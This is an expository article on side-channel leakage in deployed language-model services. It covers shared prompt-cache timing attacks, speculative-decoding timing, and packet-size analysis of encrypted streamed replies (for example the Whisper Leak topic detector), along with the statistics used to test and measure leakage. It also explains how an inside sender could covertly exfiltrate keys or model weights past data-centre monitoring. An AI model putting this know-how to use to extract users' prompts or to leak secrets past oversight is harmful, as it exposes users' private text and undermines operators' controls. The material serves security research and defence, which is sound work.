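# Side-channel leakage in deployed machine learning systems and detection-based security standards

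## What side channels are and how AI services create them

A side channel is an unintended route by which a computer system gives away information about the data it handles. A system can return the right answer to the right person, encrypt everything on the way, and still leak, because the data can affect how long the answer takes, how large the encrypted messages are, or how much power the chip draws. *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, links the term to cryptosystems and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as things an attacker could exploit.

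Services built on large language models (programs that write text piece by piece) leak in the same way. They process private text from many customers on shared machines, and the amount of work they do depends on the text. Suppose a company sends a long contract to a chatbot provider with a question about it, and the provider stores its intermediate results to avoid processing the contract twice. If the provider shares that store among customers, a rival who sends the same contract a few minutes later gets a reply that starts sooner than it otherwise would, and so learns that somebody else has been working on the contract.

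Covert channels are closely related to side channels, and the term is older. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Barring the program from writing files and sending messages is not enough. It can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine can detect the resulting changes in its own speed and decode them as ones and zeros. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes "not intended for information transfer at all". The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book, broadened the term. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, quotes them as defining a covert channel as any communication channel that lets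 a process transfer information in violation of the security policy. This definition includes shared files and other storage, which Lampson had classed separately.

Under either definition, a covert channel differs from a side channel in that someone inside wants the message to get out. The physical medium can be identical. The contract example becomes a covert channel if a program inside the first company sends an agreed text to the provider to mean "one" and stays silent to mean "zero". Unlike the victim of a side channel, a willing sender can repeat the message and add error correction to help the receiver, which makes a weak signal far more useful. Lampson pointed out that, with suitable coding, any nonzero effect on the system can carry information reliably, although the rate may be very low.

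### Three attackers

The passive observer could be anyone able to record encrypted traffic between a user and a service, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, an internet provider, or an intelligence agency with access to a cable. The observer sees when messages pass and how large they are, but sends nothing to the service, so the service's logs hold no trace of them.

The active prober is a customer, or someone with a customer's credentials, who sends requests and learns from how the shared system responds. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) analyses a deliberately weak prober who holds a few ordinary accounts, stays within the rate limits, and has no control over or knowledge of other customers' traffic. The prober sees only the timing, content, usage figures and bills of their own requests. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes how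 a prober might attack a customer-support application that puts hidden account details, including the customer's name, in front of each question. The prober sends requests containing guesses at the name, looks for the one that comes back faster, and then moves on to the next field.

The inside sender is within the protected boundary and transmits on purpose. It may be an employee, a machine's operator, or a planted or corrupted program. Gligor's guide leaves out channels that only administrators can exploit, because a trusted administrator has easier ways to disclose secrets. The same reasoning applies to an AI company, where an engineer who can copy files to a memory stick doesn't need a covert channel. Covert channels begin to matter once someone has blocked the easier routes, for example by monitoring everything that leaves a data centre.

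### The path of a chat request

When a user types a question, the application encrypts the words, but a passive observer can still see how many bytes it sends, when it sends them and the address of the service. The byte count lets the observer estimate the prompt's length.

The provider's gateway decrypts the request and chooses which of several running copies of the model will handle it. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, split the user's wait for the first piece of the answer into time in the gateway and network, time in the queue, and time in execution. The gateway's own time does not depend directly on whether the provider has stored results for the text, but its choice of copy can, because many gateways prefer the copy that already holds results for the opening of the prompt. That copy may have a longer or shorter queue than the others.

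The request then waits to join a batch. Graphics processors are efficient only when they handle many requests together, so the serving software runs in steps and processes a group of requests in each. Under continuous batching, which *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) describes, new requests can enter between steps instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish. The paper also claims that schedulers favour requests whose text is already in the cache. Some can, but all ten mainstream schedulers whose code and documentation Sun and Xiao read admit waiting requests in arrival order by default. Each step has a budget of tokens (words or fragments of words), for instance 2,048 for the open-source engine vLLM on one common type of processor. How long a step lasts depends on everything in it, so one customer's delay depends partly on other customers' requests.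 An active prober could try to infer what those requests involve from the timing of their own, but it is doubtful how much they would learn on a large service. In the *Isonomy* tests on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini interfaces, Sun and Xiao added prompts of roughly 100,000 tokens and found no effect on other requests beyond measurement noise.

When its turn comes, the request enters prefill, the phase in which the model processes the prompt. For each token, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The engine stores them in memory as the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them for every token of the answer. A prompt cache keeps them after the request ends. On a cache hit, when a later prompt begins with the same text, the engine reuses the stored keys and values for that text and computes only the rest.

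The match must start at the beginning of the prompt. vLLM splits the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's label, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. The stored blocks stay until the engine needs the memory, and Sun and Xiao report that providers describe retention times from about five minutes to 24 hours. Commercial providers now generally limit sharing to a single account, organisation or workspace, which protects against outsiders but not against other users of the same account.

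A cache hit is clearest in the time to first token, the delay before the answer begins. Pennas and colleagues found that the gap between hits and misses widens with longer shared openings and larger models, and narrows on faster processors. Heavy load can erase the gap, because requests then wait in the queue for much longer than the time the cache saves. The active prober measures this delay on their own requests. A passive observer can measure it on someone else's, as the time between the outgoing prompt and the first returning packet, but cannot choose the text.

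A cache hit can change the price of a request as well as its response time. OpenAI turns prompt caching on by default for its supported models and discounts reused input by up to 95 per cent. Interfaces that report cached tokens to the customer and charge less for them reveal the hit without any need to measure timing. Lampson listed the bill as a leak in 1973. The owner of the service must get a copy of each bill, so a program could encode a customer's data in it. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel and estimated that a suitably restricted format could reduce the information it carries to a few bits or tens of bits.

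After prefill, the model enters the decode phase and produces the answer one token at a time. Many services speed this up with speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead, the main model checks the guesses together, and the engine keeps those before the first one that fails. More guesses in a row pass when the text is predictable, so the timing of the output depends on what the model is writing. *Speedbumps* (2026), a study of attacks on this technique, credits Carlini and Nasr with showing that these timing differences leak information about users' queries to a remote observer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) classes this leak as traffic analysis, because packet sizes can also reveal the number of accepted guesses. In mixture-of-experts models, which route different tokens through different parts of the network, the time each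 step takes also varies with the content of the text as well as its quantity.

Last, the service streams the answer, sending tokens as the model produces them so the user can start reading. Encryption adds a nearly constant overhead to each message, so if every token or small group of tokens travels in its own message, the message sizes follow the lengths of the words. The passive observer then collects a long series of message sizes and time gaps from a single reply. A service that sent the answer only once it was complete would expose little more than the answer's total length and the total time.

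AI services run on physical machines whose power draw, memory traffic and emissions vary with the computation. Someone with a sensor in the building, another program on the same hardware, or the machine's operator can measure these signals.

Nearly all of these leaks come from features working as intended. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* includes continuous batching, prefix caching and speculative decoding among the components of a modern high-throughput system. Caching and speculation save time by doing less work when the text allows it, so the time saved can reveal information about the text.

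### The secrets and their sizes

Prompts and responses are the most exposed secrets, because every stage above handles them. A provider also has to protect the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), its architecture, the encryption keys and passwords on its machines, and the unpublished research ideas of its staff. These secrets differ in size by a factor of billions. The last column below shows how long each would take to leak at 47 bits per second, the rate Gligor calculates for a leak through a file table in a Unix system.

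| Secret | Rough size | Time at 47 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone recently sent a given text | 1 bit | a fraction of a second |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 5 seconds |
| Architecture: number of layers, widths and similar settings | a few hundred bits | several seconds |
| Research idea in 100 words | 2,000 bits | under a minute |
| Prompt of 256 to 16,384 tokens | 4,000 to 280,000 bits | 1.5 minutes to 1.6 hours |
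| Weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 560 billion bits (70 gigabytes) | about 375 years |

The range for prompts comes from Sun and Xiao, whose main tests used secret texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens and whose further tests, on other processors and a larger model, went up to 16,384. The other figures are calculated at 17 bits per token, which is enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of about 128,000. Real text is predictable and compresses well below that. An attacker may also need much less than the whole text, since the topic of a medical question is useful without its wording and a single sentence can convey a research idea. A small fraction of a model's weights, by contrast, is of little use. A cap on a channel's rate can therefore make a large model take centuries to leak while a key still leaks almost immediately.

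### The ideal, and three ways of falling short of it

Computer scientists have a precise name for the absence of any leak. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference between two groups of users: whatever the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see. Their test is a thought experiment. Take any sequence of commands *w* that all users might give, and strike out every command from group *G* to get a shorter sequence *w′*. Group *G* does not interfere with a user *u* if, for every possible *w*,

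output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *w′*.

If that equation always holds, *u* cannot learn anything about *G*, not even whether *G* was there.

The result of such a test depends on what counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function captured all the information the system gives its users, and they left aside what users might learn in other ways. A system can therefore pass on paper but leak through its timing if the model does not include time. Sun and Xiao include timing in their requirement for a language-model service. An attacker's observations must follow the same probability distribution whether or not the text they ask about was in the cache. Those observations include the arrival time of every token of every later request, the content, the usage figures, the bill and any refusal. This requirement is very demanding because it covers every later request.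 Delaying one suspiciously fast reply does not satisfy it if the time saved lets the next customer's request finish early.

Few shared systems come near that standard, so designers choose among weaker responses. They can close a particular channel, usually by ending the sharing that creates it, as when a provider gives each customer a separate cache. They can also leave the channel open and limit its rate with noise or delays, which Lampson suggested as a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage. Gligor's guide adds deterrence, in which designers leave the channel usable, record its use, and let would-be users know that the records will expose them. He required that nobody be able to evade the audit and that it not mistake innocent activity for leakage. He also noted that the Orange Book required vendors to provide the ability to audit covert channels but did not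 require anyone to use it.

Deterrence is difficult because, as Lampson saw at the outset, a program that leaks information generally leaves no sign, whereas one that computes a wrong answer leaves the customer with evidence. Deterrence works only if someone builds a means of detection, the attacker does something detectable, and the attacker wants to avoid being caught. Cryptographers call an attacker with that aversion a covert adversary. An active prober must send requests and an inside sender must disturb the system in some pattern, so both do something that can be detected. A passive observer on the network does not, so the only defense is to close or narrow the channel.

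## How leakage is found and measured

A tester can run Goguen and Meseguer's thought experiment on a real system. The tester sets up two situations that differ only in the secret, records everything the attacker could see in each, and tries to tell the two sets of records apart.

Sun and Xiao apply this two-world test to a shared prompt cache. The victim sends a secret text in the hit world and a text of the same length that nobody else uses in the miss world, with everything else unchanged. The attacker then sends a request that begins with the secret text, which matches stored results only in the hit world. Each trial is randomly assigned to one of the two worlds and uses fresh text, so that results cached in one trial don't affect the next. The two texts need to be the same length because a longer one would keep the machine busy longer, and the attacker might notice that even if the cache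 leaked nothing.

### Advantage

The attacker's advantage is the probability that they answer "cached" in the hit world minus the probability that they answer "cached" in the miss world. Suppose replies are fast, medium or slow with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent in the hit world and 10, 30 and 60 per cent in the miss world. An attacker who answers "cached" when the reply is fast and "not cached" otherwise has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the two worlds are equally likely, that attacker is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

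A different rule might do better or worse, so a designer needs to know the highest advantage that any rule could reach. It equals the total variation distance between the two worlds:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Here *v* runs over every record the attacker might see, and P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities of that record in the two worlds. The best rule is to answer "cached" exactly when the record is more likely in the hit world. In the example the distance is ½ (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the attacker's simple rule was already the best.

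Sun and Xiao use this distance to define security. They call a service (β, ε)-secure if replacing every text that a victim shares with other accounts by fresh random text changes what any group of other accounts sees by a distance of at most ε. The limit β restricts how fast the group may send requests and tokens. The condition must hold for every pattern of traffic, including an otherwise idle machine, because an attacker can wait for a quiet moment. The definition assumes that the victim's own behaviour does not reveal the secret, for instance through the length of the answers they request.

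The definition also limits how well an attacker can guess among many candidates. Suppose the attacker knows that a prompt is one of 16 equally likely texts of equal length, and that the service reads content only when it looks texts up in the cache. If the most likely candidate has probability *m* before the attack, the attacker guesses right with probability at most *m* + (1 − *m*) × 2ε. Here *m* is 1/16, so with ε = 0.05 the limit is about 16 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a blind guess.

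Experiments can only estimate the advantage. With 60 trials in each world, which is typical of Sun and Xiao's tests under load, the standard error can be as large as 0.09. That is small enough to detect an advantage of 0.98 but not to tell 0.05 from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 could take 20,000 trials per world.

### The t-test and its threshold

Laboratories that test encryption chips often begin by checking only for any detectable difference, most commonly with test vector leakage assessment (TVLA). Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*. Their firm, Cryptography Research, had presented it at a NIST workshop in 2011. They wanted to spare laboratories from trying an ever-growing list of attacks. Because TVLA checks for a difference instead, a chip can fail without anyone having extracted its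 key.

In the best-known version, the tester runs the chip many times with a known key, giving it one fixed input in some runs and random inputs in the others. Each run produces a trace, a series of thousands of power measurements. At every point in the trace, the tester compares the two groups using Welch's t statistic:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s²_A / n_A + s²_B / n_B)

The numerator is the gap between the group averages. The denominator, calculated from the variances *s*² and the numbers of traces *n*, is how much that gap would typically vary by chance. Testers usually report a leak when *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) put the chance of crossing that threshold at about 6.8 in a million when the averages do not differ.

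*Rosita++* (2021) points out that this chance of a false alarm applies to a single comparison, and a trace contains many. With 10,000 independent points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 7 per cent, and with 100,000 it is about half. Goodwill and colleagues therefore require two separate experiments and fail a chip only if the results of both cross the threshold at the same point and in the same direction.

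The same arithmetic works for response times. Suppose a cache hit saves 10 ms on average and response times have a standard deviation of 50 ms. With *n* measurements in each group, *t* averages 10 / (50 × √(2/n)), which reaches 4.5 when *n* is about 1,010. Even then, chance variation leaves *t* below the threshold in half of all tests. A sample-size formula in Whitnall and Oswald's *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* gives about 1,430 measurements per group for an 80 per cent chance of detection.

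With one measurement of this leak, an attacker's best rule has an advantage of only 0.08 if the noise follows a bell curve. With 1,000 measurements taken under the same condition, and knowledge of what each world looks like, the attacker would almost always be right. A failed test therefore does not show how dangerous a leak is. *Rosita* (2019) makes this point about TVLA, and Whitnall and Oswald add that a large enough sample will always reveal arbitrarily small differences. The danger depends largely on how many measurements an attacker can get. Someone holding a chip may be able to repeat an encryption thousands of times, while someone probing a prompt cache may get only one useful reading of each text.

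Passing is even harder to interpret. The test's 99.999 per cent confidence level refers to how rarely a leak-free device would exceed the threshold at one point. How often a leaky device would pass depends on the size of the leak and the number of traces, and Whitnall and Oswald found that the TVLA specification does not discuss it. *POLARIS* (2025) is therefore wrong to describe an implementation as protected with 99.999 per cent confidence if *t* stays within the threshold. Standaert's *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (2017) objects to using TVLA alone to declare devices "safe" when nobody has defined the word.

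A pass applies only to the inputs tested and the number of traces collected, and it depends on good measurements. Goodwill (2017), in *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing*, warned that evaluators may be new to finding the signal and wanted vendors to supply schematics and trigger signals.

Even with perfect measurements, the t-test compares only averages. Suppose a reply always takes 100 ms in one world and takes either 50 or 150 ms in the other, with equal odds. The averages match, so the test finds no difference, even though an attacker can identify the world from a single reply.

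Mikulec and colleagues found a less extreme case on a small neural network in an embedded device that shuffled the order of its calculations to make power measurements harder to interpret. They used the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions, and set its threshold to give the same nominal false-alarm rate as TVLA. The test flagged points in the trace that TVLA's t-test had missed. Using two of the points it selected, they recovered the byte that sets a model weight's order of magnitude.

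A chi-squared test can also detect differences beyond averages, but its result depends on how the tester bins the measurements. A neural network trained to separate the two groups of measurements can find patterns spread across many points, but it needs separate data for training and validation.

### An audit of commercial prompt caches

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, ran a two-world test on 17 commercial providers in September and early October 2024, using ordinary accounts and computers in California. They tested whether each provider cached prompts and, if so, whether it shared the cache among one user's requests, within an organisation, or among all customers.

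Their null hypothesis was that one user's prompt had no effect on how quickly a second user got a reply. For the miss condition, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which nobody could plausibly have sent before. For the hit condition, the "victim" account sent such a prompt up to 25 times, and the "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. They limited each answer to one token, so the total response time was the time to first token.

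Each test used 250 timings from each condition, collected in random order. Gu and colleagues compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fractions of replies that have arrived by any given time. They counted only gaps in which cache hits were faster. To declare that a provider was caching, they required a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they tightened that threshold when they ran several versions of a test. A test with 25 victim requests per prompt used about 34 million prompt tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat interfaces.

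The researchers first tested the easiest case, in which one user repeats an identical prompt, and tested whether the cache was shared more widely only where they found caching. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache among all customers.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.80 |
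| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.84 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.77–0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.70–0.71 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.78–0.79 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.90 |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 0.79–0.86 |

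Average precision measures how well an observer could pick out hits from individual response times. Guessing would score about 0.5 because the two groups were the same size, and perfect sorting would score 1. Where the table gives a range, timings from the client's clock and from the server produced different scores. Some prompts in the hit condition may have reached a server that had not cached them, which would lower the score. This could also explain why the OpenAI and Azure embedding models needed 25 victim requests when most of the others needed one.

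The scores fell towards chance as prompts became shorter or had less of their opening in common, and were fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size when testing the Fireworks service, but Pennas and colleagues found a wider timing gap with larger models.

The audit did not detect caching at Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI or Together AI. One of the auditors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which the team tested in the same way as the others. The DeepSeek result was a false negative. DeepSeek reported the number of cached tokens with each reply, so the auditors knew they had produced cache hits, but they found no significant difference in timing. The token counts also confirmed DeepSeek's statement that it kept each user's cache separate. The other eight negative results could mean that a provider did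 not cache the prompts or that the timing test missed the caching.

The audit also showed that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, had to be "decoder-only" if it was a transformer, a detail OpenAI had not disclosed. The model replied faster to prompts that had the same opening but different endings. A model can reuse stored results for a shared opening only if it processes each token without looking at later ones, as decoder-only transformers do.

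Detecting a known prompt is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues looked for a practical way to recover prompts token by token but did not find one, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and a single wrong token would end the search. Repeating the measurement was also difficult, because the attacker's first attempt may put the text in the cache, and later attempts may then hit the cache whether or not anyone else sent it.

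The team reported its findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache among all customers before the paper came out. Fireworks now separates its customers' caches and, according to Sun and Xiao, gives timing attacks as the reason.

Intermediaries can undo the separation between customers. *CacheProbe* (2026) tested three major providers and found that all of them isolated customers who connected directly. But customers who went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, could detect one another's prompts. By default, OpenRouter used its own credentials for all of them, so the providers treated them as one organisation. Customers who supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter stayed separate.

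### Measuring leakage in bits

Advantage suits yes-or-no questions. For larger secrets, researchers often measure leakage in bits, and the right measure depends on what they want to know.

Mutual information measures how much an attacker learns on average. It is the uncertainty about the secret before the observation minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

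S is the secret, O is the observation, and H is entropy, roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the secret.

Min-entropy leakage measures how much an observation improves the attacker's single best guess. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the guess is right after the observation to the probability before it. If there are 16 equally likely prompts and an observation raises the probability of a correct guess from 1/16 to 1/4, the leakage is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

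Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can differ greatly. Suppose one device always reveals 8 bits of a random 64-bit key, and another reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. Both leak 8 bits of mutual information, but an attacker is left with 2⁵⁶ possible keys on the first device and has a 1/8 chance of getting the key from the second. Min-entropy leakage is 8 bits for the first device and about 61 for the second.

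Channel capacity measures leakage from an inside sender, who can choose a code to suit the channel. It is the highest mutual information per signal that any choice of signals can achieve, multiplied by the number of signals per second. In the earlier example of a 10 ms gap under 50 ms of noise, suppose a sender transmits ones and zeros and the receiver labels each reply fast or slow. Each reply can carry only about 0.0046 bits, but at ten replies a second, a good code could deliver a 256-bit key in about an hour and a half. A single reading of the same signal gives an attacker an advantage of only 0.08.

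Sun and Xiao criticise an older timing defense because it guarantees only a limit on the total number of bits leaked over a long run, and an attacker may need just one bit.

### When targets are rare

When a passive observer is searching for a few conversations among a great many, recall and precision also matter. Recall is the share of target conversations that the observer's detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are targets. Even a tiny false-positive rate, the share of ordinary conversations that the detector flags, can make precision very low because ordinary conversations far outnumber targets.

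Advantage does not account for how rare the targets are, so a detector with a higher advantage can have much lower precision. If there are 100 target conversations among a million ordinary ones, a detector with 20 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent flags 20 targets and 100 ordinary conversations. Its advantage is 0.20 and its precision is about 17 per cent. A detector with 98 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent has an advantage of 0.96, but it flags 98 targets and 20,000 ordinary conversations, so its precision is about 0.5 per cent.

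Sun and Xiao give the equivalent figures for their cache attack. In a retrospective analysis of trials at up to half the machine's capacity, the attacker wrongly answered "cached" in one of the 782 trials where the text was not cached, which puts the true false-positive rate below 0.61 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the rate is below that limit, a positive answer is right at least 62 per cent of the time when one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, and at least 14 per cent of the time when one in 1,000 is.

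A detector usually gives each conversation a score, and the observer chooses the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. Lowering the threshold increases recall and usually reduces precision. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which the cache audit calls average precision, summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. A detector that scores conversations at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of targets in the data, so the same AUPRC can be excellent on one dataset but poor on another.

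In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to score an attack that infers the topic of a conversation from encrypted traffic. For each model, they recorded about 10,000 conversations on the target topic and up to 11,716 on other subjects. Random scoring would have an AUPRC of about 46 per cent on that mixture, but 0.01 per cent with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the target topic. They therefore also projected their detectors' precision at the 10,000-to-1 ratio. For several models, the projected precision was 100 per cent at 20 per cent recall but only 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall.

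The steep drop probably comes from a single false alarm. If each test contained a fifth of the ordinary conversations, about 2,343, one false alarm would be a false-positive rate of 0.043 per cent, and precision at 50 per cent recall would be exactly 10.5 per cent. On the same assumption, a projected precision of 100 per cent means that the detector raised no false alarms in about 2,343 ordinary conversations. That could easily happen even if its real false-positive rate were as high as 0.13 per cent, in which case precision at 20 per cent recall would be about 1.5 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively. Showing that a detector works at a ratio of 10,000 to one requires tests on far more ordinary conversations.

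### Searching for unknown leaks

A two-world test needs a secret to vary and something to observe. Some tools automate the search for where a leak occurs. *SPARC* (2026) examines a processor design before manufacture. It simulates the processor handling the same inputs under two different keys, so any consistent difference must come from the key. For each clock cycle, it uses totals based on how many bits are set and how many have changed as a proxy for power draw. It flags the cycles where *t* crosses 4.5, then looks for the signals and instructions responsible. *Rosita* and *Rosita++* also aim to remove power leaks from cryptographic code automatically.

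Such tools can find a leak only in the quantities their designers chose to simulate or record. Testers can also miss a leak if they expect it to take a particular form. Sun and Xiao tested vLLM with a model that combines two kinds of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another). They found that a request took 11 to 25 ms longer if another account had cached its opening, even though the request itself got no cache hit. Gu and colleagues looked for faster replies in their audit, so they would not have counted this slowdown as a sign of caching.

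A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. An attack's advantage is a lower bound on the total variation distance, apart from sampling error, and a better attack may reveal more. Sun and Xiao tried to detect a cached text of 1,024 tokens on a machine running at a quarter and at half of its capacity. Their advantage was at most 0.19 when they used the response time of the request that could hit the cache, and at least 0.98 when they used the timing of the attacker's other requests. A tester who had tried only the first method might have concluded that ordinary traffic hid the leak.

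A proof can set an upper limit on the leakage from any attack, including attacks nobody has invented, if its assumptions hold. Sun and Xiao's proofs assume that the duration of a processing step depends only on the number and length of the requests in it, plus noise unrelated to the cached text. The proofs therefore don't cover mixture-of-experts models, whose speed varies with the content. The assumption is also only approximately true of graphics processors that run faster after a pause, because a cache hit can cause the pause.

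## What encrypted network traffic reveals

TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" web addresses, leaves message sizes visible to a passive observer. The ciphers it commonly uses combine each byte of text with a byte from a secret stream, so the encrypted version is exactly as long as the original plus a fixed overhead. Ciphers that work in fixed blocks obscure the size slightly by rounding it up, for example to a multiple of 16 bytes. Neither kind of cipher alters the timing of messages, so a chatbot that streams its answer may expose hundreds of sizes and arrival times.

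*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate token lengths from the sizes of DeepSeek's encrypted messages. Each message from the chatbot contains 102 bytes of fixed data and one token, so a 107-byte message contains a five-character token. DeepSeek's model splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability", and an observer can work out their lengths, 5 and 7. DeepSeek's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, packs up to three tokens into a message, with about 264 bytes of fixed data for each. An 804-byte message must therefore hold three tokens, and subtracting 3 × 264 gives their combined length of 12 characters.

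Message arrival times also show how fast the model is working. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at a time and keeps those that pass a check, so the chatbot's messages arrive in bursts. Bursts of one, three, two and one messages mean that the model accepted groups of tokens of those sizes.

### The first attacks

Many sentences share the same series of token lengths, but grammar and common phrases rule out most candidates. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to propose sentences that fit an observed series. Under ideal conditions, they reconstructed 29 per cent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55 per cent. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts AI models, responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token.

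Padding of that kind doesn't hide timing. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, attacked speculative decoding and related methods that speed up easy text more than hard text. They sent each of two prompts to a model about 100 times, recorded the gaps between packets, and fitted a statistical profile to each set. They then matched a victim's traffic to the closer profile. They requested exactly 150 tokens each time so that the attack couldn't rely on the length of the answer.

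On open-source systems, the researchers could tell the two prompts apart almost every time and identify a conversation's topic with more than 90 per cent precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. They recovered phone and credit card numbers only from open-source systems. This required an active attacker who controlled part of the victim's prompt, as a company might if its app sends requests from the user's device.

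In *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*), Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues tested whether an observer could identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent by counting the tokens that arrived after each round of guessing and checking. Choosing at random would succeed 2 per cent of the time. Across four speculative decoding schemes, the observer was right 78 to 100 per cent of the time when the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, was 0.3. At a temperature of 1.0, accuracy ranged from 24 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. An eavesdropper with no idea what the user might ask would have a much harder task than choosing from 50 known prompts.

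### Whisper Leak

In the Whisper Leak attack, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to detect a single topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, from "Hey, is money laundering illegal?" to questions about legal precedents. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, shuffled among unrelated questions from Quora. They added extra spaces at random positions to make every prompt unique, so that prompt caching would not distort the timing.

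A standard packet-capture program recorded the sizes of the encrypted records and the time gaps between them. McDonald and Bar Or trained three kinds of classifier on these sequences: LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step; and DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on English text. For DistilBERT, they sorted the sizes and gaps into 50 bins each and gave every bin its own "word". They trained on 80 versions of the target question and tested on the other 20, repeating this with five random splits.

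The table gives the best classifier's median score for ten of the models. Random scoring would get about 46 per cent. The last column uses the 10,000-to-1 projection, where a figure of 100 per cent is unreliable because it is based on too few ordinary conversations.

| Model and host | Tokens per message | AUPRC | Projected precision at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% |
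| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | 1.0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| o1-mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.9% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft Azure | 1.0 | 93.4% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% |

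Seventeen of the 28 models had a projected precision of 100 per cent at 20 per cent recall, and eight still did at 50 per cent recall. In McDonald and Bar Or's detailed results, 13 models had an AUPRC of 98 per cent or more and 17 were above 97 per cent, although they write that 17 were above 98 per cent.

For the most exposed models, message sizes carried nearly all the information. Sizes alone gave an AUPRC of 99.4 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service, while timing alone gave at most 65.4 per cent. With Claude 3 Haiku, which put about six tokens in each message, either feature alone gave about 80 per cent, and the two together gave 91.2 per cent. GPT-4o mini was easier to attack through OpenAI than through Azure, so the host also mattered. Larger messages probably help explain why the Gemini models leaked less, but they can't explain the low score for Nova Pro, which sent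 one token at a time.

The researchers collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Azure, with 9.4 ordinary conversations for each target conversation. Training on more of them strengthened the attack with all three classifiers, and DistilBERT improved the most. Changing the temperature made no statistically significant difference.

The experiment doesn't show how specific the detector was. The Quora questions covered subjects as varied as rainbows and job interviews, but McDonald and Bar Or didn't test money laundering against closely related topics such as tax evasion, so the classifier might have learned to recognise answers to short legal questions in general. They also tested only single exchanges. They expect longer conversations to leak more, and the variety of real traffic to make the attack harder.

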